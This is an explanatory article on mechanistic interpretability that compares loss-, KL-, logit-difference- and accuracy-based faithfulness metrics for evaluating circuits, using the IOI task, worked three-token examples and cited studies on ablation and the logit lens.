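# When loss-based and accuracy-based faithfulness metrics disagree about a circuit

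## Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how the parts of a neural network compute its output. They usually explain a behaviour by proposing a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they think produces it. To test the proposal, they ablate everything outside the circuit, replacing the output of those components with something uninformative, and compare the result with the full model. The closer the match, the more faithful the circuit. A language model outputs tens of thousands of scores, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and metrics differ in how they reduce a comparison of two such lists to a single number. Some depend only on which token ranks first, while others measure how far ahead it is or how probability is spread over all the tokens.

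A component can look essential by one of these metrics and dispensable by the other. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, gave the model OLMoE 1B-7B sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The model's raw score, or logit, for the right name exceeded its logit for the wrong name by 3.95 on average. Ablating five attention heads cut this logit difference to 0.95, but the share of prompts on which the right name ranked first rose by 0.6 percentage points from 58.6%.

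### From components to logits

OLMoE, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every head and MLP layer reads from the residual stream, which is the sum of the initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, and adds its own output to it. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts this sum into one logit for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

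The unembedding is linear, so converting the whole sum to logits gives the same result as converting each term and then adding. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) point out in the course notes *Formulation* that each component's contribution can therefore be read in logits. For example, one head might add 2 to the logit of "Mary" while another subtracts 1. The separation is slightly less exact than this because a normalisation step rescales the total before the unembedding. More importantly, later components take the outputs of earlier ones as input, so removing a head removes its own contribution to the logits and also changes what later heads do.

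Researchers specify which parts of a model a circuit keeps by representing the model as a graph. The nodes are operations, usually attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge from one node to another means that the second takes the output of the first as an input. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) defines a circuit as a subgraph containing the input, the output and some of the edges between them, and calls everything else its complement. Some studies use finer nodes, such as a head at a single token position, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses single neurons. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that ablating a node affects every later component, while ablating an edge affects only one receiver and so risks fewer side effects.

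### Four kinds of ablation

An ablated component must still output something, because later components take its output as input. The crudest choice is zero, which is arbitrary. Later components may rely on the component's average output as a constant offset, so zero ablation can do damage unrelated to lost information.

Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set and preserves whatever is constant, so the choice of prompts matters. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, averaging over similar sentences would preserve the information that one name occurs twice, since that is true of all of them. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names.

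Resampling replaces a model's internal values with those from a run on another prompt. If the prompt is well chosen, this can remove one piece of information and leave the rest. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Inserting values from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but not the language or the kind of fact in question, while using an Italian version of the original sentence changes the language but keeps the landmark.

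The newest of the four, optimal ablation, uses a learned constant. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, observe that a replacement value can hurt a model's performance in two ways. It deletes information about the prompt, which is the effect a researcher wants to measure. It can also "spoof" later components by giving them information that is false or unlike anything they received in training. To keep the second effect small, Li and Janson search for the constant that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. When they ablated the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time, the resulting loss for the median component was a third of the loss under mean ablation and a ninth of the loss under zero ablation. Because the search for the constant minimises a loss, the method favours loss-based metrics.

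The replacement value also helps define the task. Miller and colleagues observe that under zero ablation, a circuit must include the components that determine that a name comes next, whereas under mean ablation, the replacement values already provide that information and the circuit only has to pick the right name.

### Keeping only the circuit, or removing one part

Researchers use ablation to test sufficiency and necessity, and both tests need a metric to measure how much the output has changed. In a sufficiency test, they keep the circuit, ablate everything else, and check whether the metric stays near its value for the full model. In a necessity test, they ablate only one component, or one group of components, and measure how far the metric falls. Xu's experiment on the five heads was a necessity test.

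Necessity and sufficiency tests can give different results even when they use the same metric. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with logic gates. In an OR gate, either of two heads can supply the answer. Ablating one does nothing because the other remains, so a necessity test that ablates one head at a time misses both, but a circuit containing only one of them passes a sufficiency test. In an AND gate, the model needs both heads, so ablating either one breaks the behaviour, but neither is sufficient by itself.

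A component can appear dispensable for at least two reasons. The metric may not capture what the component does, or another component may have compensated for its loss. Such compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which other components restored about 70% of the lost contribution to the logits, which leaves a drop that a continuous metric can still detect.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

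The sentences about Mary and John come from a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt names two people, repeats one of them as the subject of the second clause, and stops where the other name, the indirect object, should come. Wang and colleagues introduced the task in 2022 to study GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Over 100,000 prompts, they measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name, and the model ranked that name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven groups.

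The circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Nine heads in three groups detect the repetition. They are active at the second "John" (or, for two helper heads, just after the first), and they record that the name has come up before and where. At the end of the prompt, four *S-Inhibition Heads* (S for subject) pick up this record. They affect the output mainly by adding this information to the signal that controls where the three *Name Mover Heads* attend, which steers those heads away from "John". The Name Movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to, raising its logit.

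The two *Negative Name Mover Heads* attend to the same name as the Name Movers but lower its logit, so disrupting them increases the logit difference. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model less confident, which limits its training loss when it is wrong. The researchers found the *Backup Name Mover Heads* by accident when they ablated all three Name Movers at once. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over the copying. They added the eight most influential of these heads to the circuit. They suspected that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, had made the model robust to such losses, but they did not test this.

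Language models do not all divide the labour in this task the same way. Xu searched for heads with the same attention patterns in three more recent models of about a billion active parameters. When dependence was measured by accuracy, one model depended most on heads that attend to the previous token, another on S-Inhibition heads, and OLMoE on Name Movers.

For the sufficiency test, Wang and colleagues kept their 26 heads, each only at the token positions where it has its role in the circuit, and mean-ablated all the other heads. The average logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which is the source of the often-repeated figure that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance. This figure covers only attention heads. The MLP layers kept running, and the model cannot do the task at all if every MLP layer after the first is removed. The figure also depends on the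 ablation method; Miller and colleagues got scores from below zero to above 100% for the same circuit by changing the method.

### Performing the task and behaving like the model

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria. *Faithfulness* means that the circuit performs the task as well as the full model does. *Completeness* means that the circuit contains every component the model uses for the task, so ablating the same components in both leaves the two alike. *Minimality* means that every component in the circuit makes a difference, at least after some of the others are removed.

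The IOI circuit did reasonably well on faithfulness and on minimality, with every component having an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. It did less well on completeness. The circuit and the model stayed close when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but a search for the most damaging sets found some for which their logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, nearly the whole of the original logit difference. A cruder circuit left out all the Backup and Negative Name Movers, along with a few minor heads. It was less complete but scored as more faithful, with a logit difference only about 0.1 away from the full model's. Some of the omissions probably cancelled out, since removing the negative heads raises the logit difference and removing helpful ones lowers it.

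The formal minimality criterion can accept a circuit that contains unnecessary nodes. In a post from a 2023–24 research training programme, Niels and Iván describe a toy model in which one node always outputs +1 and another always outputs −1. Removing either node alone ruins the result, so both count as necessary and the circuit counts as minimal, even though removing both would not affect the result.

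The wording of the first criterion raises a deeper problem. Performing a task as well as the model is different from behaving like the model, because the model makes mistakes. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, report that GPT-2 small is 92% accurate on IOI. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% on its own set of prompts. A circuit that answered every prompt correctly would do better than the model at the task, and so would misrepresent it.

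Shi and colleagues use "faithfulness" only for how closely a circuit matches the model, and one of their tests compares the two on each prompt. If the circuit and model were interchangeable, each should outscore the other about half the time. The IOI circuit failed this test, along with tests of whether knocking it out removes all the information relevant to the task and whether it contains unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues still found that the published circuits they examined were far from random subnetworks, so the failures are stronger evidence against treating the circuit as an exact account of how the model does the task than against treating it as a rough description.

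Mueller and colleagues found researchers using "faithfulness" for both ideas, sometimes within one study, so they split it into two metrics. Their *circuit performance ratio* rewards a circuit for including components that help with the task. Their *circuit-model distance* penalises any departure from the full model's behaviour, even if the circuit does better. A researcher who wants performance therefore has reason to drop the Negative Name Movers, while one who wants the circuit to behave like the model has to keep them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition between circuit-finding methods, adopted both metrics. Both are based on the logit difference, so a circuit can achieve a perfect distance of zero by matching the model's preference between two chosen answers, whatever it does to the logits of all the other tokens.

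## What each metric computes from the model's outputs

A three-token vocabulary of "Mary", "John" and "the" makes the differences between faithfulness metrics easier to follow. Suppose that on an IOI prompt where "Mary" is correct, the full model gives these tokens logits of 5, 2 and 1. Circuit A gives them 2.5, 1 and 0.5, half the model's logit for each token. Circuit C gives them 5, 2 and 7, so it matches the model on both names but ranks "the" first. On a second prompt, the model's logits are 2.1, 2.0 and 0, so the two names are nearly tied. Circuit B swaps the names' logits, giving 2.0, 2.1 and 0.

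Softmax converts logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Below, p(t) is the probability the full model gives token t, and q(t) is the probability the circuit gives it. All logarithms are natural.

| | Model, first prompt | Circuit A | Circuit C | Model, close prompt | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits (Mary, John, the) | 5, 2, 1 | 2.5, 1, 0.5 | 5, 2, 7 | 2.1, 2.0, 0 | 2.0, 2.1, 0 |
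| Probability of "Mary" | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.07 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Loss recovered | 100% | 77% | −100% | 100% | 74% |
| KL divergence from the model | 0 | 0.14 | 1.96 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Logit difference | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Logit difference recovered | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | −100% |
| Top answer | Mary | Mary | the | Mary | John |

Both rows of recovery percentages assume that a fully ablated model gives all three tokens the same logit. Circuit C gets the best possible score for logit difference but a very poor one for loss. Circuit B does well on loss and has almost no KL divergence, but its logit difference has the wrong sign, so its answer is wrong.

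### Probability, loss and loss recovered

The most direct metric is q(correct), the probability that the circuit gives to the correct answer. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the same quantity:

loss = −log q(correct)

The loss is zero if the circuit assigns probability 1 to the correct answer, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Because the loss is logarithmic, the change in loss depends on the ratio between the old and new probabilities. A fall from 0.90 to 0.80 adds 0.12 to the loss, while a fall from 0.11 to 0.01 adds 2.4, though both are drops of ten percentage points.

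In terms of logits, the loss is the logarithm of the softmax total minus the logit of the correct answer. Adding the same constant to every logit changes both terms equally, so the loss stays the same. Raising the logit of any wrong answer increases the total and therefore the loss. Swapping the logits of two wrong answers doesn't change the loss. For example, a circuit with logits of 5, 1 and 2 has exactly the same loss as the model, even though it swaps the model's values for "John" and "the" and so reverses its second and third choices.

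A loss of 0.31 means little without something to compare it to. Loss recovered puts it on a scale that runs from a baseline to the full model:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − circuit's loss) ÷ (baseline loss − full model's loss)

This measure comes from causal scrubbing, a method for testing hypotheses about neural networks that researchers at Redwood Research published in 2022. The method resamples the internal values that are irrelevant under the hypothesis and measures how much the loss rises. Its baseline was the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the prompts, which made them unrelated to the model's predictions. For a circuit, the natural baseline is the loss of the fully ablated model.

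Loss recovered can depend as much on the baseline as on the circuit. If the ablated model gives all three tokens the same logit, its loss is log 3, or 1.10, and circuit A recovers 77% of the gap. If ablation instead made the model confidently wrong, with a loss of 3, the same circuit would recover 92%. Circuit C would go from −100% to 30%, even though its loss is about twice the loss from equal logits. Loss recovered can also exceed 100%, because a circuit can have a lower loss than the model it came from.

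### KL divergence

Loss compares the circuit with the correct answer. KL divergence compares it with the model, over the whole vocabulary:

KL(p‖q) = the sum over all tokens t of p(t) × log(p(t) ÷ q(t))

KL divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio of the full model's probability to the circuit's for each token in the vocabulary, weights it by the full model's probability, and sums the results. The sum is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, which means that the two lists of logits differ by at most a constant.

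KL divergence is how much higher the circuit's loss would be than the full model's, on average, if the "correct" answer were drawn at random from the full model's own distribution. It therefore needs no labeled answers, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) count among its advantages in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. A researcher can apply it to any next-token prediction without choosing which tokens to compare.

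The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Conmy and colleagues put the full model first and the circuit second, as does *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). In this order, the metric penalises a circuit most for giving low probability to tokens that have high probability under the full model. Reversing the order weights each token by the circuit's probability instead of the full model's. This raises the divergence from 1.96 to 3.19 for circuit C, which gives "the" a probability of 0.88, and from 0.14 to 0.21 for circuit A.

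KL divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a circuit does better or worse than the model. A circuit with logits of 7, 2 and 1 is more confident in the right answer than the model is. Its loss is 0.01, compared with 0.07 for the model, but its KL divergence is still 0.07, half that of circuit A. KL divergence also rises with changes unrelated to the task. If a component affects only the relative chances of "the" and "a" after "gave a bottle to", removing it changes the KL divergence even though the choice between Mary and John stays the same.

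### Logit difference

Logit difference narrows the comparison to two tokens:

logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

Subtracting the two tokens' log-probabilities gives the same number as subtracting their logits, because the softmax total is the same for both tokens and cancels out. The logit difference is therefore the log odds of Mary over John.

To express this as a share of the model's behaviour, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, subtract a baseline from both the numerator and the denominator. Applied to circuits, the formula is:

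share recovered = (circuit's difference − ablated model's difference) ÷ (full model's difference − ablated model's difference)

A value of 0 means the circuit does no better than the ablated model, and a value of 1 means it matches the full model. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit is a simpler ratio that doesn't subtract a baseline. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a version for subject-verb agreement, which adds up the logits of all the singular verbs and subtracts those of the plural verbs. The best score is again 1, but a circuit with a larger logit difference than the full model scores above 1. Conmy and colleagues count this as a weakness, since a search that maximises the logit difference can exceed the full model's value without penalty.

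Logit difference suits transformers because the logits are a sum of contributions from the model's components. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 gets a score of 1, regardless of what the other components contribute. But its effect on the probability of the correct name depends on how likely that name was without the head.

The metric also removes effects that the two names share. Zhang and Nanda give the example of a head that raises the logits of all names. The head makes the model more likely to produce a name but doesn't affect which one, so the subtraction cancels its contribution. This is also why circuit C can score 100% even though it would not complete the sentence with a name.

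Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a logit difference can also mislead because it can grow when the correct answer's logit rises or when the incorrect answer's falls. This matters in experiments that start from a corrupted prompt and try to restore the original answer, because the model usually favours the incorrect answer on the corrupted prompt. Suppose its logits there are 2 for the correct answer, 5 for the incorrect one and 1 for another token, so the difference is −3, while the difference on the uncorrupted prompt is 3. An intervention that breaks the model and makes all the logits equal would bring the difference to 0, which the normalised formula would count as recovering half the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the individual logits or log-probabilities to see which of the two answers' values changed.

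### Task accuracy and answer agreement

Accuracy-based metrics keep only the identity of the top token:

task accuracy = the share of prompts on which the circuit's top answer is the correct answer

answer agreement = the share of prompts on which the circuit's top answer is the full model's top answer

Agreement and accuracy are equivalent on prompts that the model gets right. On a prompt that it gets wrong, a circuit that reproduces the mistake scores higher on agreement but lower on accuracy. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) scores circuits by agreement, computed separately for prompts that the model answers correctly and incorrectly. It also uses a signed margin, the logit of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong answer, which is negative when the model makes an error.

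Both metrics depend on which tokens count as possible answers. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* defines a set of candidate answers for each prompt and takes the highest-scoring candidate as the model's choice. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counts a circuit as correct on an IOI prompt if it gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name. By that rule circuit C is correct, because "the" is not a candidate. Accuracy over two candidates is the share of prompts with a positive logit difference, so, like the logit difference, it is unaffected by the scores of other tokens.

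Chen and colleagues used this criterion to find two subnetworks of GPT-2 that both scored 100% on IOI but shared only 4.1% of their combined edges. This is good evidence that different sets of edges can favour the right name, but not that the subnetworks would produce a name at all, particularly as Chen and colleagues set everything outside them to zero.

Researchers can also loosen the criterion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports how often the correct token is among the circuit's top one, top five and top ten predictions. If the correct token is "Mary" and only "the" ranks above it, the circuit fails the top-one test but passes the other two.

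Multiplying every logit by the same positive number never changes their order, so accuracy-based metrics give the same result for circuit A and the full model on every prompt. They are also unaffected by any other change that keeps the same token on top. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this makes them a poor guide to how much each component contributes, because a model's answer usually depends on many components, none of which is decisive alone. Suppose four heads each add 1 to Mary's lead over John and the rest of the model subtracts 0.5, so that Mary leads by 3.5. Removing any one head leaves Mary ahead, so accuracy doesn't change. If a researcher removes all four in turn, the lead falls to 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and then −0.5. Accuracy changes only at the last step, so the whole effect is attributed to whichever head was removed last, whereas the logit difference falls by 1 with each head.

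The table below shows how a single change affects each metric when the circuit starts with the model's logits of 5, 2 and 1.

| Change to the logits | Probability and loss | KL divergence | Logit difference | Accuracy and agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same constant to all | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Multiply all by 0.5 | Changes | Changes | Halves | No change |
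| Raise "the" from 1 to 4 | Changes | Changes | No change | No change |
| Raise "the" from 1 to 7 | Changes | Changes | No change | Changes, unless only names are candidates |
| Swap "John" and "the" | No change | Changes | Changes | No change |

### When the metrics have to agree

The margin is the leading token's logit minus the runner-up's. If every logit moves by less than half the margin, the top answer cannot change, because the leader stays above the midpoint between the two and every other token stays below it. On the first prompt the margin is 3, so changes smaller than 1.5 cannot alter the answer. On the close prompt the margin is 0.1, so the limit is 0.05. Circuit B moves both names' logits by 0.1, which is enough to reverse their order.

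In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, Wu and Xu (2026) prove a margin condition of this kind for a different problem. Two programs running the same model can round numbers differently and produce slightly different logits, and Wu and Xu wanted to know when this would change the model's behaviour. Their condition compares two lists of logits, so it applies equally well to a model and a circuit.

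The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Circuit A lowers Mary's logit by 2.5, which exceeds the limit of 1.5, but "Mary" still comes first. Part of that drop is a shift common to all three tokens, which has no effect on the probabilities. Wu and Xu remove such shifts by using the *span*, the largest signed change in any logit minus the smallest. Another token can overtake the leader only if it gains at least the margin relative to the leader, so the top token stays the same whenever the span is smaller than the margin. Circuit A changes the logits by −2.5, −1 and −0.5, so its span is 2, which is less than the margin of 3.

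The span also limits the KL divergence. Wu and Xu prove that the divergence is at most one eighth of the square of the span. For circuit A this gives a limit of 0.5, compared with an actual value of 0.14. For circuit B the span is 0.2 and the limit is 0.005, almost exactly the actual value. A circuit whose logits all stay close to the model's, apart from a common shift, will therefore have a low KL divergence on every prompt. It will also keep the model's answer on every prompt where the margin is larger than the span.

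It is also possible to reason from KL divergence to the answer. Let g be the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two tokens. If the runner-up is to overtake the leader, the leader's loss of probability and the runner-up's gain must add up to at least g. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so it must be at least g/2. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality states that KL divergence, in nats, is at least twice the square of this distance. Putting these together,

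KL divergence needed to change the top answer ≥ g² ÷ 2

A token further down the ranking has an even larger gap to close, so the bound covers every possible change of answer.

On the first prompt, "Mary" has a probability of 0.936 and "John" has 0.047, so the gap g is 0.89 and the answer can change only if the KL divergence is at least 0.40. Circuit A's divergence is 0.14, so it must still answer "Mary". On the close prompt, g is only 0.047 and the bound falls to 0.0011. Circuit B's divergence of 0.005 is above that bound, so its answer could have changed, even though most researchers would consider a divergence of 0.005 negligible. The same KL divergence can therefore rule out a changed answer on one prompt but not on another.

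A circuit that keeps the model's answer can still have an arbitrarily large KL divergence. For example, a circuit with logits of 5, −100 and 1 ranks "Mary" first and has a loss of only 0.02, lower than the model's. Its KL divergence is 4.7, more than twice that of circuit C, because it gives almost no probability to a name to which the model gives nearly 5%.

The two families of metrics can therefore disagree in two situations. If the margin is large, a component can affect the probabilities considerably without changing the answer, so it looks important by loss and KL divergence but dispensable by accuracy. If the margin is tiny, a component can change the answer while barely affecting the probabilities.

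Wu and Xu's measurements on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show the role of the margin. They ran the model on 500 questions in nine software configurations and found no violations of their bounds in 7,000 comparisons. Switching between two implementations of attention in a 16-bit number format changed the most affected logit by 2.08 on average, but changed the top token on only 8.0% of prompts. Changing how many prompts the model processed at once changed the most affected logit by 0.28 on average and the top token on 1.0% of prompts. The top token changed mostly on prompts where the margin between the top two tokens was small. An ablation can change logits much more systematically than rounding errors do, but the experiment confirms that the top token often stays the same after a large change in the logits and occasionally changes after a small one.

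### The softmax curve and factual recall

Even two continuous metrics can disagree about where in a model a computation happens. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found an example in GPT-2 XL, using prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". Earlier research had suggested that the model retrieves such facts in its MLP layers while processing the last token of the subject (here, the end of "Eiffel Tower").

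Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of prompts about different subjects. They corrupted the subject by replacing it with another, such as "The Colosseum", or by adding random noise to its tokens' initial vectors. Then they restored the original outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at one token position and measured how much of the original answer returned. They repeated this for every position and range of layers, and compared the total effect at the last subject token with that at the middle subject tokens.

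| Method of corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject, the last token had more than four times as much effect as the middle ones when measured by probability, but only about a fifth more when measured by logit difference. When they used noise instead, the two metrics disagreed about which position mattered more. The probability results alone would have strongly supported the idea that the last token is special, but the logit difference results would have given it little or no support. Zhang and Nanda also tested the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and again found that the choice of metric affected which tokens seemed important.

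The shape of the softmax would produce a gap in this direction. When one token's logit rises by a small amount, its probability p rises by about p × (1 − p) times that amount. This factor is largest when p is one half and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. Suppose only "Paris" and "Rome" are possible, and corruption leaves "Paris" 5 logits behind. Restoring one set of layers raises the "Paris" logit by 2 and its probability from 0.7% to 4.7%. Restoring another set raises the logit by 4 and the probability from 0.7% to 26.9%. The second effect is twice as large in logits but more than six times as large in probability. A position with moderately more influence than its neighbours will therefore stand out much more in probability than in logits.

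The softmax curve may explain only part of the gap. The probability of "Paris" also rises if a layer raises the logits of all city names equally, because "Paris" then gains on every token that isn't a city, but the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" stays the same. The ratios alone don't show how much of the gap comes from the curve and how much from these other tokens.

Probability also flattens at the upper end of the curve. Once "Paris" is 4.5 logits ahead, raising its lead by another 2 adds only one percentage point to its probability. The same increase adds 46 points when it moves "Paris" from 1 logit behind to 1 ahead. Log-probability, which is loss with the sign reversed, avoids the flattening at the lower end but not at the upper end. It cannot rise above zero, so it hardly changes once the correct answer is clearly the most likely.

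Heimersheim and Nanda show all of these effects in one experiment on GPT-2 medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". They patched one layer after another and plotted several metrics. The rank of "Paris" changed only at around layer 15, where it jumped the last few places to the top. Its probability jumped at around layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly. After that, the log-probability levelled off. The model's internal changes were the same in every plot, but the layer that appeared most important depended on the metric.

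The correct answer's logit by itself avoids the curve, but a component that adds 2 to every logit appears to help the correct answer while leaving every probability unchanged. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), which examines how three language models choose between the letters A, B, C and D in multiple-choice questions, plots both logits and probabilities for this reason. Logits show each component's direct contribution, including components that push an answer down, which probabilities can miss. Probabilities help separate an effect on the four letters from a shift in the logits of the whole vocabulary. They also make it possible to compare models whose logits are on very different scales.

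### KL divergence when the model is nearly certain

KL divergence also has a weakness when the full model is almost sure of its answer. Circuit A halves all the model's logits and has a KL divergence of 0.14. If the model's logits were five times smaller, at 1, 0.4 and 0.2, halving them would give a divergence of 0.016. If they were three times larger than in the original example, at 15, 6 and 3, halving them would give 0.013. The logits are halved in all three cases, but the divergence is roughly ten times higher for a moderately confident model than for one that is nearly undecided or nearly certain.

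The score is low at the confident end because the formula weights each token by the model's probability for it. As the top token's probability approaches 1, the other weights approach zero and the KL divergence becomes roughly −log q(top token). If the circuit still gives that token nearly all the probability, the score is close to zero, however the remainder is divided among the other tokens. If another token takes a clear lead, the score is roughly the number of logits by which the original answer trails. For the model with logits of 15, 6 and 3, a circuit that raised "John" to 24 would have a KL divergence of about 9. When the model is nearly certain, modest damage therefore barely changes the score, but a reversal can produce a very large value, which may dominate an average over many prompts.

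Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, encountered this problem when studying chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. To test whether a model's answers depended on the written reasoning or came straight from the prompt, they blocked the direct route from the prompt to the answer and measured the KL divergence between the answers with and without that route. For a model that had become very confident after they trained it to repair faulty code, the result depended strongly on the entropy of the answer distribution (a measure of how undecided the model is), and the direction of this dependence changed as entropy rose. A gradient-based measure, which estimates how sensitive the answer is to each earlier token, varied much more smoothly. They concluded that large KL values partly reflected the instability of comparing two sharply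 peaked distributions. Ablating part of a confident model involves the same comparison, although they did not study circuits.

Computers often get very small KL divergences wrong. If two distributions differ by a small relative amount, their KL divergence is typically about the square of that amount. The usual formulas compute it by adding and subtracting much larger numbers, whose rounding errors can exceed the result. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested PyTorch's KL divergence functions in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*. For common one-dimensional distributions in 32-bit arithmetic, more than 85% of the computed values were off by at least 1% when the true divergence was around one ten-millionth. For even smaller divergences, about three in ten results were negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. In 16-bit arithmetic, errors were similarly common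 at a true divergence of about 0.001.

Such small divergences are common in circuit research. Conmy and colleagues count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and removing a single one may hardly change the output. Yang and colleagues found that numerical errors affected between 19% and 59% of the scores for individual edges in GPT-2 circuits. Replacing negative results with zero, the standard advice, leaves the errors in positive results uncorrected. Running the function at higher precision is not enough either, because its input probabilities have already lost information through rounding. Yang and colleagues instead calculate the divergence directly from the logits with a formula that adds only non-negative terms, which almost eliminates the errors.

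## Components that strengthen an answer already in the lead

Some layers increase the lead of an answer that already ranks first. Removing one of these amplifying layers shrinks the lead but can leave the answer unchanged, so they are the simplest source of disagreement between accuracy and the other metrics.

### How an amplifying layer arises

Consider a 12-layer model (layers 0 to 11) on one IOI prompt. After layer 8, the logit for "John" is 0.5 higher than the logit for "Mary". Layer 9 shifts the difference by 1.5 in favor of "Mary", which puts "Mary" ahead by 1. Layers 10 and 11 each add another 1.5 to that lead. The table shows the "Mary" logit minus the "John" logit after each layer, with and without an ablation.

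| | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Layer 10 removed | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Layer 9 removed, later layers always favour "Mary" | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Layer 9 removed, later layers favour whichever name leads | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | −3.5 |

Removing layer 10 reduces the final lead from 4 to 2.5. If these two names were the only possible tokens, Mary's probability would fall from 0.98 to 0.92 and the loss would rise more than fourfold, from 0.018 to 0.079. Accuracy would stay the same, even if layers 10 and 11 were both removed, because "Mary" would still be ahead by 1.

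The effect of removing layer 9 depends on what the later layers do. They may boost "Mary" whichever name is ahead, for example because each contains a head that copies her name from the prompt. Mary's final lead is then 2.5, the same as after removing layer 10, so the output doesn't show that layer 9 put "Mary" in front. Alternatively, the later layers may boost whichever name is ahead. They then add to John's lead, and removing layer 9 reverses the answer. A researcher can tell these cases apart by forcing "John" ahead before layer 10 and checking which name the later layers boost.

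Loss barely registers amplification once the lead is large: reducing a lead from 10 to 8.5 raises it only from 0.00005 to 0.0002. (Neurons that change the model's confidence across all tokens at once are a separate case, which the next section covers.)

### Reading the margin after each layer

Researchers look for amplifying layers with the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream after every layer. This gives a full list of logits, and therefore a margin, for each layer.

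Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured this in Mistral-7B, a 32-layer model from 2023, as it answered factual questions. They selected answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.95. The margin was no more than 0.3 up to layer 26, then rose above 4 within three layers.

This curve looks like strong late amplification, but it also reflects a late decision. The final answer settled into first place only between layers 27 and 31, and over the first 80% of the layers, the leading token matched it less than a quarter of the time. The margin compares whichever two tokens rank highest, so it doesn't show whether a growing lead belongs to an established leader or a new one.

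A more informative curve plots the final answer's logit minus that of its strongest rival at each layer. It is negative until the answer takes the lead, and any later growth is amplification. The curve has to be drawn separately for each prompt. If the answer takes the lead at layer 27 on some prompts and layer 31 on others, an average over prompts mixes layers that put the answer in the lead with layers that amplify an existing lead.

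A large late margin is weak evidence that the answer is right. Huang and colleagues found the same late surge in confident answers, whether right or wrong. They also trained a version of Mistral-7B for ten rounds on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. From the first round to the last, the average margin grew from 3.61 to 4.51 while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%.

The logit lens can also miss an answer that the model has already computed, because the unembedding is matched to the last layer and may not decode earlier ones correctly. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, found this in six transformers that make predictions from tabular data. Performance jumped at certain depths when they used the original output stage, but it was already high in early layers when they trained a separate one for each layer. A margin near zero in the middle of a language model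 may likewise mean that the answer is present in a form that the unembedding doesn't decode.

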